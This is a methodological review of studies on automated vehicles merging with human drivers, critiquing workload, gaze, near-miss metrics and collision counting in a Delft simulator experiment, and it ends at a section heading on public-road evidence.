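
### Workload among automated trucks

*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined a questionnaire with heart-rate and gaze measurements. The 63 participants, mostly young university students, drove a simulated motorway in a virtual-reality headset. The 12.7-kilometre route had three 1.5-kilometre sections where traffic joined and left by ramps.

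Each driver saw one of four layouts. Three had a lane beside the ramps reserved for automated vehicles, which extended beyond the ramp section, matched it exactly, or began and ended inside it. The fourth had no reserved lane. Every driver completed four drives of about eight minutes, in which automated trucks made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the traffic on average. After each drive, they filled in the NASA-TLX without its pairwise comparisons.

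| Layout | Average raw NASA-TLX score |
|---|---|
| Reserved lane extends beyond the ramp section | 29.4 |
| Reserved lane matches the ramp section | 40.1 |
| Reserved lane begins and ends inside the ramp section | 43.7 |
| No reserved lane | 36.6 |

The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.081, or 0.24 after correction for multiple tests), although they look large. Stable differences between drivers accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores, and each layout had only 14 or 15 drivers with usable workload data. The researchers had calculated that they needed 116 participants to detect a medium-sized effect of layout. The confidence intervals include differences of up to about 26 points between layouts, so we can't conclude from this study whether layout affects workload.

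Chen and colleagues suggest that when the reserved lane begins and ends among the ramps, drivers have to anticipate more lane changes by automated vehicles. This fits the order of the three reserved-lane scores. However, anticipating lane changes should mainly raise mental demand, whereas the strongest hints of a difference were in physical demand and effort, and even those disappeared after correction.

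The share of trucks is a better test because each driver experienced several levels of it, so researchers could compare scores from the same driver. It had no detectable effect on workload (p = 0.79). Average heart rate stayed between 80 and 84 beats per minute, and neither layout nor truck share affected it. Heart rate fell by 1.6 beats per minute with each successive drive, probably because people got used to the simulator. If a study always showed the AV last, this decline could make it seem that the AV calmed drivers.

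As the share of trucks rose from 20% to 80%, trucks went from 7.6% to 28.6% of everything drivers looked at, while cars fell from 35.4% to 11.3%. The total for all vehicles fell only slightly, from 43% to 40%. The number of separate looks at vehicles and their duration also stayed about the same.

The time drivers spent looking at trucks nearly quadrupled, but the questionnaire showed no such rise in workload. A simpler explanation than higher workload is that there were more trucks to look at. Drivers looked at trucks more when they were following one, but truck share still affected gaze after the researchers allowed for that, perhaps because trucks are large and also filled the neighbouring lanes. All the trucks were automated, so the experiment can't show whether drivers looked at them partly for that reason.

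The gaze data are also rough. The simulator recorded ten times a second which object lay in the direction of the driver's right eye, but it didn't identify fixations. The researchers excluded the 30% of drives in which fewer than half the samples hit any object. Most of the recorded "looks at cars" were hits on invisible boxes around the cars, so a glance just past a car could count as a look at it.

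### Can a score for a whole drive detect one merge?

A typical drive in this experiment lasted 493 seconds. Suppose a driver's workload is 35 throughout, except during one five-second merge, when it rises to 95. If the driver's rating reflects the average over the drive, that merge adds 60 × 5 / 493, or about 0.6 points. The confidence interval around each layout's average score extended about eight points either way, so the scores would not reliably show the effect of even several difficult merges.

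People may not average their experience over a whole drive. In the experiment on supervised automation, spoken risk ratings closely followed the worst moment of each event. If workload ratings follow the same pattern, one terrible merge could dominate the score for the drive, and researchers wouldn't know which merge was responsible. NASA-TLX refers to "the task", so drivers could rate either their average workload or their worst moment.

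Chen and colleagues have published data that could help show whether a few dangerous seconds affect a rating that covers eight minutes of driving. Drivers came dangerously close to the vehicle ahead in 63 of the 241 drives, usually for only a moment. Researchers could compare each driver's scores after drives with and without such an event.

Rating each merge separately avoids the problem but takes time. In an experiment with 40 merges, as at Delft, six ratings per merge would mean 240 ratings per person. Researchers could ask only about mental demand and time pressure after each merge, and use the full questionnaire after each block of merges with the same type of car. This would require grouping the merges by type of car, so half the drivers should meet the AV first and the other half should meet the human-driven car first.

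Researchers can also collect ratings by replaying the drive. NASA's manual suggests showing people a recording of what they did and stopping it after each segment for ratings. In a helicopter simulation and a study of supervisory control, these later ratings correlated highly with ratings given at the time. For merges, researchers could select a few from each drive and show them from the driver's viewpoint in shuffled order. Hart warns that a very different experience just beforehand can influence a rating, so an ordinary merge may seem effortless right after a near miss.

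## Measuring merging outcomes

Success in a merge is hard to define because a good result for the AV can be a bad one for the driver beside it. What the cars did should still be easier to measure than the driver's experience of the merge, which safety ratings, workload scores and gaze data describe.

Scarì and colleagues sort merges into three results: the merging car ends up ahead of the highway car, ends up behind it, or hits it. These results don't show what the merge cost the HDV driver, so it is better to report five outcomes separately:

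| Outcome | What to record | Whose success it is |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the merge | Whether the merging car enters the highway lane before its own lane ends | The merging car's |
| Going first | Which car reaches the merge point first | One car's, at the other's expense |
| Avoiding a collision | Whether the cars touch | Both cars' |
| Losing little time | Each car's travel time, minus its time on an empty road | Each car's separately |
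| Not making the other driver brake | The HDV's strongest braking and the speed it loses | The HDV driver's |

An AV that waits at the end of the ramp until the highway is empty avoids collisions and never makes a highway driver brake, but it delays everyone behind it. Going first is the least useful definition of success because exactly one car goes first in every merge without a collision. Two people merging with each other would therefore average a 50% success rate however well they drove.

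### Three measures of a near miss

Most merges end without a collision, so researchers also measure how close the cars came to one. TTC is the most common measure:

TTC = gap / (speed of following car − speed of leading car)

The gap runs from the front bumper of the following car to the rear bumper of the leading one. Time-to-collision (TTC) is infinite if the following car isn't faster, as Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) specify in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*. Researchers usually report the lowest TTC during the encounter.

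Post-encroachment time (PET), which Streubel and colleagues used at their simulated crossroads, is a simple subtraction:

PET = time the second car enters the shared patch of road − time the first car leaves it

Merging cars share a lane from the merge point onwards, so researchers have to choose a fixed place to measure PET. The merge point is the obvious choice.

Required deceleration is the steady braking that would bring the following car down to the leading car's speed just as the gap closes:

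required deceleration = (speed difference)² / (2 × gap)

Suppose an AV merges at 16 metres per second (58 km/h) in front of an HDV travelling at 20 (72 km/h). When the AV's rear bumper passes the merge point, the HDV's front bumper is 10 metres behind it. If the HDV holds its speed until it reaches the merge point, the three measures are:

TTC = 10 / (20 − 16) = 2.5 seconds

PET = 10 / 20 = 0.5 seconds

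required deceleration = (20 − 16)² / (2 × 10) = 0.8 metres per second squared

The last figure applies only if the driver brakes immediately. A one-second reaction time shrinks the gap to 6 metres and raises the required deceleration to 1.3.

The table compares this merge with two other invented ones. The HDV travels at 20 metres per second in all three.

| Merge | AV's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | TTC (s) | PET (s) | Required deceleration (m/s²) |
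|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly slow AV | 16 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Very close AV | 20 | 6 | Infinite | 0.3 | 0 |
| Very slow AV | 8 | 36 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The slightly slow AV is the most dangerous by time-to-collision (TTC), the very close one by post-encroachment time (PET), and the very slow one by required deceleration, so researchers should report all three measures.

PET also depends on what the second driver does. If the HDV driver sees the AV and brakes hard, the HDV reaches the merge point later and PET goes up. A long PET can therefore mean either that the AV left plenty of room or that the HDV driver braked to make room, and researchers need the HDV's braking data to tell which.

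### Why TTC is often undefined before a merge

Time to collision (TTC) works best when one car is catching up with another in the same lane. *hia-gat* (2026), a method for predicting conflicts on freeways, calculates it only for cars in the same lane whose gap is closing by more than half a foot per second. By that rule, a merging car and a highway car have no TTC until they share a lane, although their drivers may already have spent several seconds working out who goes first.

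Calculating time to collision (TTC) in two dimensions helps only partly. TTC assumes that both cars keep their present course, so it is infinite while they drive straight ahead in parallel lanes. Once one car steers towards the other, TTC may drop to two seconds almost at once. The calculation doesn't account for the lane that is about to end, which the drivers knew about all along.

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) uses a formula from a European regulation that can give a value before the cars share a lane. It divides the following car's distance from the merge point by the difference between the cars' speeds. If two cars are due to reach the merge point together at the same speed, they will collide unless somebody acts, but the formula gives no finite value because the speed difference is zero.

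Once the merging car starts to move sideways, a two-dimensional measure is better than the ordinary one, which misses sideswipes. Behera and colleagues' measures check for contact both lengthwise and sideways, and account for vehicles pointing in different directions. In 30 simulated cut-ins by an articulated lorry, they identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, compared with 7 for an earlier two-dimensional version.

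*Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) extends required deceleration in a similar way. Its metric is the smallest constant acceleration, in any direction, that would take the two vehicles off their collision course, so it covers steering and speeding up as well as braking. However, this is the acceleration of one vehicle relative to the other, so the same value could mean that the AV has to brake or that the HDV driver does.

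PET avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require a prediction. *PRISA* (2026), a system that uses laser sensors to assess intersections, recommends TTC for rear-end conflicts and PET for crossing or merging paths. But researchers can calculate PET only after both cars have passed, and it doesn't show how the danger developed.

### What decides who goes first

In their coupled simulator, Siebinga and colleagues projected both cars along the track instead of straight ahead, so they could detect a collision course long before the cars shared a lane. They first calculated the projected headway, the distance between the two front bumpers at the merge point if both drivers held their speed. If it was shorter than a car's length, 4.5 metres, the cars were on a collision course.

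The experiment used 11 combinations of projected headway (up to 4 metres) and speed difference (up to 0.8 metres per second). Each of the nine pairs of drivers completed every combination ten times. Drivers watched both cars in a tunnel at the start of each trial, then gained control at the same moment.

A driver who was due to arrive ahead was more likely to go first, but a driver who was faster was less likely to. If two cars are due at the same time, the faster one must still be further from the merge point when the drivers gain control, and its driver usually let the other car go. Siebinga and colleagues fitted this equation to the results, where p is the probability that the left driver goes first, h is the left car's projected lead in metres and v is its extra speed in metres per second:

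log[p / (1 − p)] = −0.32 + 1.15h − 3.41v

For evenly matched cars, the equation gives the left driver a 42% chance of going first, which is not significantly different from 50%. If the left car has a projected lead of 4 metres at equal speed, the chance is 99%. If it is 0.8 metres per second faster but due at the same time as the other car, the chance is about 5%. In five of the ten unequal starts, the driver on the same side went first in every collision-free trial across all pairs.

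The researchers also measured conflict resolution time, which runs from the moment the drivers gain control until they are no longer on a collision course. This time can differ even between merges that end safely. It was longer when the driver with the weaker starting position went first. For example, when one car was projected to be 4 metres ahead and was 0.8 metres per second faster, their model predicts about 0.5 seconds if that car goes first and 1.8 seconds if the other does.

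In most trials without a collision, both drivers helped resolve the conflict. One sped up and the other slowed down, often as soon as they gained control, which suggests they already had compatible ideas about who should go first. Recording only the car that slowed down would have missed the other driver's contribution.

The set-up may have made this cooperation easier. Each person merged 110 times with the same partner and could learn the partner's habits. They also watched from above, which makes speeds easier to judge, and didn't have to steer. On a real ramp, the highway driver usually has priority, so the effect of a head start could be quite different.

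### Why the comparison needs two human drivers

The outcome of a merge depends on the cars' starting positions and both drivers' actions, so it can't be attributed to one car alone. If an AV goes first in 80% of merges, it may drive aggressively, it may usually have started ahead, or the other drivers may have been willing to let it go first.

Researchers have drawn hasty conclusions about human drivers in this way. According to Siebinga and colleagues, an earlier study of recorded traffic labelled highway drivers "rude" if they overtook a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed to let it in. Some of the "rude" drivers may have been too far ahead to do anything else.

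A human-human baseline solves much of this problem. Two people merge from a set of controlled starting positions and speeds, and then an AV replaces one of them under the same conditions. Suppose the ramp car goes first in 50% of merges between people and in 80% when an AV drives it. The starting conditions can't explain that difference, so it must come from how the AV drives or how people respond to it. Scarì and colleagues made this kind of comparison and controlled the starting conditions by keeping both cars on cruise control until the merging lane began.

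The baseline also shows how difficult the task is. People crashed in 2.8% of merges in the coupled simulator, so a 2% collision rate for an AV there would not be obviously bad. But the rate depends on the set-up. Siebinga and colleagues told drivers to hold their initial speed while avoiding a collision, and the steering wheel vibrated if they strayed too far from that speed. Both may have discouraged drivers from giving way. But drivers also had some reason to be careful, because after a collision they had to wait 20 seconds, longer than a whole trial.

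A merge between two participants produces one outcome, even if both fill in a questionnaire. Counting a collision once for each driver would record the same event twice and overstate the amount of evidence.

### How many merges are enough

An AV with no collisions in a short experiment may still crash fairly often. If the true chance of a collision is p per merge, the chance of n independent merges without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

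(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 40 merges without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 7%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 collision-free merges. To show that an AV crashes less often than the pairs in the coupled simulator, researchers would need about 107 consecutive merges without a collision, even if they treated the human rate of 2.8% as exact.

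Comparing two low rates takes many more. Collision rates of 1% with a human driver and 3% with the AV, as in the Delft merging experiment, are a realistic example. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 0.84 and 1.96, and the number of merges needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)²

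n = 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004 ≈ 764

Even then, researchers would expect only about 8 collisions in one condition and 23 in the other. A standard correction for such small counts raises the required sample to about 860 merges per condition. With 200 per condition, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 30%, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the AV is as safe as a person.

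These figures assume independent merges, but one reckless driver can cause several collisions. If each driver completes m merges in a condition and ρ is the correlation between results from the same driver, researchers comparing separate groups must multiply the sample by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 merges per driver and a correlation of just 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, which raises the requirement from 764 merges to about 1,490 in each condition, or 75 drivers per group. Having the same drivers complete both conditions can reduce this increase, because a reckless driver then affects both rates.

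### How well near misses predict crashes

Near misses are far more common than collisions, so researchers can compare how often they occur using smaller samples. This helps only if near misses and collisions are correlated. *PRISA* cites some evidence that they are, from validation studies in which simulated conflicts at signalised intersections correlated significantly with real crash records.

But a low TTC usually doesn't lead to a crash. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) calculated two-dimensional TTC for ordinary lane changes. It fell below 2 seconds, a common threshold for danger, in 16% of the lane changes that drivers had to make and 9% of those they chose to make. It fell below 1 second in 6% and 4%, respectively, which is still far more often than lane changes end in collisions.

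*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that there is no agreed threshold for danger unless time-to-collision (TTC) is very low, and that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. If an AV has half as many merges with a TTC below 2 seconds as human drivers do, it may well be safer, but we can't conclude that it will have half as many crashes.

A stricter test is whether a measure can separate dangerous encounters from safe ones. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied this test to two-dimensional TTC, time advantage (a predicted version of PET) and an emergency index based on the deceleration needed to avoid a conflict. They used recordings from two studies of everyday driving, 100-Car and SHRP2.

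They also tested two newer scores. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026) developed one in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*. It learns how much space vehicles normally keep in given conditions and flags unusually small gaps. Li, Zhong and colleagues trained the other by comparing pairs of moments, for example treating a moment just before an impact as more dangerous than an earlier one in the same event.

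Each measure raised an alarm when it crossed a threshold. The table shows how often it raised a false alarm in a safe sequence, averaged over thresholds that caught at least 90% of dangerous events:

| Measure | False alarms, 100-Car | False alarms, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 20% | 48% |
| Time advantage | 16% | 56% |
| Emergency index | 16% | 55% |
| Unusually small gaps | 17% | 24% |
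| Learned from comparisons | 3% | 14% |

On SHRP2, the three traditional measures raised false alarms in about half of safe sequences. Li, Zhong and colleagues attribute the decline in performance to differences between the datasets. For example, the dangerous events from SHRP2 were all crashes, while those from 100-Car included near-crashes. The measures may be better at recognising near misses than crashes, which would be a serious weakness in a substitute for crash data. The 100-Car results probably also overstated the measures' performance, because the researchers had removed any safe sequence with braking above 1.5 metres per second squared.

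The newer scores did better, but each has limits. An unusually small gap isn't always dangerous, and at a ramp where everyone merges too closely, small gaps are normal. Jiao and colleagues found that their score outperformed existing measures in several kinds of encounter, including merges. Li, Zhong and colleagues did not report separate results for merges.

Tracking errors can also distort the results. *HERMES* (2026), a method for predicting conflicts at intersections, cites a comparison in which automatically calculated PET was generally more robust than TTC, though both were less reliable than values from accurate trajectories.

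Hard braking is easier to record than crashes and occurs on far more roads. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Road segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers accounted for road type, ramps and number of lanes. One merge between two California freeways had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and hard braking there was over 70 times as frequent as on the average freeway in the state.

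However, the coefficient linking hard braking to crashes was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, so researchers can't use one conversion rate everywhere. The result also applies to places rather than vehicles, so it doesn't show that a car that makes others brake is more likely to crash. A busy merge can cause both hard braking and crashes, whichever cars are using it.

The Android Auto data come from the car that braked and don't identify the car that made it brake. An AV developer that counted only its own vehicles' hard braking would likewise miss any hard braking they caused in human-driven vehicles.

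## A simulator experiment that used all four measures

Scarì and colleagues recorded merging outcomes, perceived safety, workload and subjective ratings in a merging experiment at Delft. They concluded that an AV can merge about as successfully as a person while making other drivers work harder and feel less safe. The evidence that those drivers had a worse experience is suggestive, but the evidence that the merges went equally well is weak.

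Twenty people took part, in ten randomly assigned pairs. Their average age was about 26, and most were students or researchers at the university who already knew about AVs and human-robot interaction. Both members of each pair wore virtual-reality headsets and drove with a steering wheel and pedals, so each saw the road from inside a virtual car and could look around for the other car.

### The merges

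The track was a one-lane highway with a merging lane beside it. Both cars began on cruise control, and the drivers could only steer. At the start of the merging lane, a road sign and a sound signalled that they had full control. The researchers asked the drivers to drive as they normally would and to exceed the 80 km/h limit only in critical circumstances.

After ten practice merges with each other, participants drove 40 recorded merges in random order. Each person merged with their partner ten times from the highway and ten times from the ramp, and did the same with an AV. In the AV trials, both participants drove on the highway or both drove on the ramp, and each met a separate AV.

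The researchers told participants that they would meet only each other on the road. They wanted to reproduce ordinary traffic, where people may not know what is driving the car beside them. They also wanted to keep attitudes to automation out of the results and stop people looking for differences between the cars. The participants' cars were yellow and blue, and the AVs were green and grey, but the researchers did not explain the colours.

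The AV used Sadigh's controller, which Scarì and colleagues had to adapt. The original models a car as a moving point, so they substituted a model that accounts for steering. They also matched the limits on acceleration, braking and steering to the simulated car and re-tuned the reward weights.

### How the researchers took each measure

Drivers used two buttons on the steering wheel to report **perceived safety** throughout each merge, and the current value appeared in the middle of the wheel. For the main comparison, the researchers used the value at the moment the merging car crossed the lane marking.

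They measured **workload** by how long drivers looked towards the other car, from when the drivers gained control until the centre of the merging car crossed the marking. They added the head and eye angles to get the direction of gaze. A look counted if this direction was at least as far to the side as the other car, or beyond 50 degrees. In one example merge between two people, the driver looked four times for a total of 2.22 seconds.

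The **subjective ratings** came from a questionnaire after the last merge. It asked participants:

- how well they had understood the other participant's intentions, from 1 to 5
- whether cars of different colours had behaved differently
- if so, how large the differences were, from 1 to 5
- in their own words, what the differences were
- in their own words, how the differences had affected their driving.

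The **merging outcome** was whether the cars collided and, if not, whether the merging car ended up ahead or behind. The researchers excluded merges with collisions from all the other analyses, which creates problems.

### What they found

| Measure | Result with the AV, compared with a human driver | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 11 compared with 3 | Not significant |
| Merge order, participant on the highway | Little difference | Not significant |
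| Merge order, participant on the ramp | Participants merged ahead less often | p = 0.024 |
| Time spent looking at the other car | Longer from both the highway and the ramp | Significant, but the text gives no p-value |
| Perceived safety at the end of the merge | Participants felt safe less often and unsafe more often | The text gives no p-value |

In the questionnaire, 13 of the 20 participants said they noticed differences between the colours. On average, those 13 rated the size of the differences at 3.75 out of 5.

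Their comments were mostly critical of the AVs. One participant said the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another described "abrupt speed changes". A third called the yellow car normal but the green and grey ones "aggressive, reckless".

Seven of the 13 said they had become more cautious, for example by leaving more room or letting the other car go first. Five had taken the initiative, for example by speeding up to merge in front. The remaining participant reported only a slight effect.

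### Counting merges between two participants

Scarì and colleagues report 200 trials in each of the four situations, with 3 collisions between human drivers and 11 with the AV. The 3 collisions occurred in 200 separate merges, not 400, because each merge between two participants counts as a trial for both the highway driver and the ramp driver. Ten pairs drove 20 of these merges each. The AV trials don't overlap in this way, because each participant met their own AV, so the 11 collisions occurred in 400 merges.

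The collision counts also look inconsistent. Scarì and colleagues list two for the highway and one for the ramp, but every crash between two participants involves a highway driver and a ramp driver, so the counts should be equal. They seem to have counted each human-human collision once but each human-human merge twice, which would halve the collision rate for people.

The table compares three ways of counting. The p-values were calculated for this report by applying Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, to the paper's published figures.

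| What is counted | Human-human | With the AV | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each collision once, but each human-human merge twice | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 11 of 400 (2.75%) | 0.06 |
| Each collision and each merge once | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 11 of 400 (2.75%) | 0.4 |
| Each participant in each merge | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 11 of 400 (2.75%) | 0.3 |

If the human collision rate were 3 in 400, the AV would have crashed nearly four times as often as people did, and the result would only just miss the usual 5% threshold. A reader could then reasonably suspect that the AV was more dangerous and that the experiment was slightly too small to prove it. With each merge counted once, the AV's collision rate is less than twice the human rate, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance. Counting participants instead of merges gives the same two rates but a lower p-value, because each crash between two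 people counts twice.

So the correct count weakens the case that this AV was more dangerous, but it doesn't show that the AV was as safe as a human driver. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the same counts runs from about half to about ten times the human collision rate.

These figures also don't account for the possibility that one or two of the 20 drivers were involved in several of the AV collisions. One participant wrote that the green and grey cars would "slow down, skid and crash", which may describe more than one bad merge. Scarì's *Data underlying the MSc. thesis* provides raw driving data from all ten sessions, so other researchers could check how many collisions each pair had.

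Researchers at Delft have counted merges in different ways. In their earlier simulator, Siebinga and colleagues counted each encounter once, which gave 90 trials per condition. They also allowed for differences between pairs of drivers. This was useful because, when neither car had an advantage, their model gave the left driver a 24% chance of going first in one pair and a 54% chance in another.

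In *Human decision-making at roundabouts*, Elsayed (2025) had five pairs of people drive 80 trials per pair in a similar virtual-reality simulator. Elsayed reports collisions in 8 of 800 trials, or 1%, but that total counts each of the 400 encounters twice, once for each driver. If the eight collisions were separate crashes, the rate was 2%.

### Two drivers' answers from one merge

Safety ratings and gaze data are worth collecting from both drivers, because one can be alarmed while the other is calm. But their responses are related, since both are reacting to the same merge. *What interdependence can tell us about collaborative learning* (2018) describes the same problem among people who study in pairs. Analysing learners as separate individuals overstated the statistical significance of the results. Averaging the two partners' scores avoided this but removed the differences between them,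 which in a merge are often what researchers most want to know.

Ignoring the pairs can also make a real effect harder to detect. *Comparing raw score difference, multilevel modeling, and structural equation modeling methods* (2025) explains that the calculated uncertainty may be too small for factors that differ between groups and too large for factors that vary within them. Every Delft participant met both people and AVs, so the main comparison is within pairs, and an analysis that ignored the pairs could have missed an effect. It could also have exaggerated the effect if the AV bothered some drivers much more than others. A mixed-effects model would handle both problems by keeping each driver's results separate and accounting for the driver and pair they came from.

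### Merge order did differ

Participants on the ramp merged ahead of the AV significantly less often than they merged ahead of another person. Merge order is a traditional measure, so this result conflicts with Scarì and colleagues' claim that someone who looked only at traditional measures would have judged the AV comparable to a human driver.

The evidence for this difference is moderate. The researchers tested merge order from the highway, merge order from the ramp, and collisions. Multiplying the p-value by three to allow for the three tests raises it from 0.024 to 0.072. But the text gives no test for the safety ratings, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss this result as slight and then put much weight on those ratings.

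Both the AV and the participants could have caused the difference. Some participants said certain cars had tried to get ahead, which suggests the AV held its place on the highway more firmly than a person would. Others said they had deliberately let the AVs go first. Neither behavior is necessarily a fault, because the highway driver usually has priority. But a ramp driver who wants to merge ahead and can't may well have a worse experience, which the collision count wouldn't measure.

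### What the looking time measured

The increase in looking time is the best-supported difference in experience, because it was significant from both the highway and the ramp. Drivers may look for longer because they need more time to understand the AV, but caution, curiosity and the other car's position can also have this effect. The experiment had no secondary task or workload questionnaire to help tell these explanations apart, so Scarì and colleagues go too far in taking the increase as confirmation of the first.

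Even when both drivers were human, as in Elsayed's roundabout experiment, drivers closer to the point of conflict looked at the other car for longer. They often used the accelerator or brake shortly after a look. A long look can therefore be part of deciding when to act, whether or not the decision is difficult. *The relation between humans' interactive behavior and fixation behavior* (Bogaart, 2023) also studied gaze in a coupled simulator, relating it to how drivers interact rather than using it to measure workload.

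The rule for detecting a look could also have inflated the difference on the ramp. It would count any glance to the side beyond the other car's direction as a look at that car, including a check of the lane marking or the verge. If the other car is in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, its direction is only about 10 degrees from straight ahead when it is 20 metres ahead, and about 5 degrees at 40 metres. This mistake is therefore easiest to make when the other car is ahead, and ramp drivers ended up behind the AV more often than behind a human driver.

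Merging behind can also take longer, because the driver has to wait for the other car to pass, and a longer merge raises total looking time. These two problems apply mainly to the ramp. When participants were on the highway, merge order hardly changed but they still looked at the AV for longer, so something else was probably involved.

The lack of mirrors could also affect the highway result. Participants said that driving without them differed from real driving and that the headset was tiring. Scarì and colleagues suspect that fatigue reduced head movements in later trials. Random ordering should have spread that effect across merges with people and merges with AVs, so fatigue more likely reduced the difference than created it. The missing mirrors are a bigger concern if the AV tended to stay beside or behind the driver.

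Researchers could test several of these explanations with the existing data by adjusting for the length of each merge and the cars' positions, and by counting only looks that landed on the car itself.

### Safety at one moment

In their discussion, Scarì and colleagues link the drop in perceived safety to merges in which the participant was on the ramp and the AV was on the highway. This is plausible because the ramp driver's lane is about to end, so that driver is affected most if the AV doesn't make room. The explanation also fits the change in merge order. But if the drop occurred mainly on the ramp, it would be misleading to say that drivers in general felt less safe with the AV.

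The moment the researchers chose has a different meaning for each driver. The ramp driver decides when to cross the lane marking and may wait until it feels safe, so any fright could have come earlier and passed by the time of the measurement. The highway driver doesn't control when the AV crosses, and seeing it cross just ahead may be the most alarming part of the merge. A highway driver who had just become frightened might not yet have pressed the button.

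The full recordings could show whether either of these things happened. Scarì and colleagues averaged the recordings around the end of the merge and saw the same trend, but did not test it statistically. Testing every moment separately would have produced some false positives. A better test would compare one summary chosen in advance, such as the lowest value each driver reported, between the same driver's human and AV merges.

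The safety measure may have interfered slightly with the gaze measure, because a driver who glances down at the steering wheel display to check the setting is not looking at the other car. Every participant used the buttons in both kinds of merge, so the design can't show how often this happened.

### "Aggressive" and "unpredictable" were comments

Scarì and colleagues list aggressiveness and predictability as examples of their subjective ratings, but participants never rated either on a scale. The words came from open answers, and the researchers do not count how many people used each one. Readers therefore cannot tell how much more aggressive the AV seemed than a human driver, or whether most participants found it more aggressive.

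The comments also mix two complaints that drivers in the New York experiment made about different AVs. Some described a car that didn't seem to know what to do, and others described a reckless or pushy one. Without a count of each, an engineer can't tell which problem was more common.

The question about intentions used a scale, but the answers can't show whether participants rated the AV differently from the human drivers. Participants gave one rating for "the other participant", who they thought had driven every car they met. The average was 3.5 out of 5. Someone who would have given their partner 4.5 and the AV 2.5 might answer 3.5, as might someone who found both equally clear. Asking the question once for each colour would have solved this.

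Scarì and colleagues suggest that the AV's unpredictable and aggressive behaviour could explain both the longer looking times and the lower perceived safety. They could check this by comparing the 13 participants who noticed differences with the 7 who didn't. If the 7 also looked longer at the AV and felt less safe, that would mean the AV's driving can affect people who don't consciously notice it.

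### What the colours did

The colours let participants link what they remembered to a kind of car without being told that some cars were automated. Without the colours, participants would have struggled to say after 40 merges which kind of car had done what. The researchers expected people to ignore the colours if the cars all drove alike.

But some participants used the colours while driving. One treated green or grey as a warning, saying they would overtake when they could foresee dangerous behaviour "because of the colour of the car". This driver's safety ratings, gaze and choice of whether to go first could have reflected earlier merges as well as the current one. On a real road, this would happen only if drivers could recognise an AV as they approached it.

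Also, each colour always marked the same type of car, so any effect of colour itself would look like an effect of automation. Drivers might look longer at a grey car than a yellow one simply because grey may be harder to see against a grey road. Familiarity is another possible cause, because participants had ten practice merges with their partner's car but none with the green or grey AVs before the recorded merges began.

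The questionnaire then asked directly whether cars of different colours had behaved differently, which suggests that they had. Scarì and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led people to see some behaviour as abnormal. The 13 positive answers are hard to interpret without knowing how many people would say yes when there was no difference. Researchers could find out by having the partner's car appear in two colours at random. If 10 of 20 people also reported a difference between those two colours, the 13 positive answers would be weak evidence that people had noticed a real one.

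The two AV colours offer a partial check of this kind. The paper describes only one controller, so the green and grey cars should have driven alike. Yet one participant singled out the green car as indecisive, another singled out the grey car's acceleration, and a third was more careful only around the grey car. Each may have been remembering a single merge, but their answers show how easily people can judge a colour from a few encounters. Researchers could also swap the colours between pairs and let people practise with every car.

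### What the deception achieved

The researchers did not mention AVs, so participants didn't know they had encountered one and could not rate it lower simply because they distrusted the technology. This avoided a problem that affects many studies of automation, and it makes the complaints about green and grey cars more convincing.

This AV also responded to what participants did, unlike the scripted cars in most such studies. Participants believed that a person was driving it.

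However, that belief can change how people judge a car. Participants might also have wondered why their partner drove normally in a car of one colour and badly in cars of two others, and since most of them knew the field, some may have guessed that a computer was driving. The five listed questions didn't cover whether participants suspected this. One participant did write of waiting for "the other participant" to act, so the deception worked on at least that person.

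The sources also differ on the order of the merges. *An Evaluation of the Merging Interaction between Humans and Interaction-Aware Vehicles* (Scarí, 2024), the master's thesis on the experiment, states in its abstract that participants merged with each other and "subsequently" with the AV. The later paper describes a random order. If all the AV merges had come last, tiredness and practice would have affected them most. The paper's account is more detailed and probably correct, and "subsequently" may be loose wording, but the order of the trials in the published data could confirm it.

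### One version of one controller

The human-human baseline is one of the experiment's main strengths, but it can't show which part of the AV caused a difference. Scarì and colleagues changed the controller's model of the car and re-tuned its reward, so comments about skidding and uneven acceleration may concern those changes more than how the controller predicts other drivers. They also ran the planner on a separate computer over a network and mention small synchronisation delays between the simulators. People drove without a planner, so any delay in the planner's commands would have affected only the AV.

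Scarì and colleagues call the controller state of the art, but its basic design dates from 2016, and they accept that their findings don't easily extend to other AVs. Adding two more AVs to the experiment would make the results easier to interpret. One could use the same controller with different reward weights, which would show how much the tuning mattered. The other could use the same car and planner but assume the human driver will hold a constant speed. If drivers disliked that AV just as much, the cause would probably be how the car moved rather than its attempt to anticipate them.

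## Evidence from automated vehicles on public roads

The drivers in the Delft experiment met one kind of AV for a few minutes, with no risk of injury. In several American cities, people now share the streets with driverless cars every day. Researchers can't control those encounters and can seldom question the human drivers afterwards, so most of the evidence covers either what drivers did or what they remember.

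### How close drivers cut in ahead of an AV

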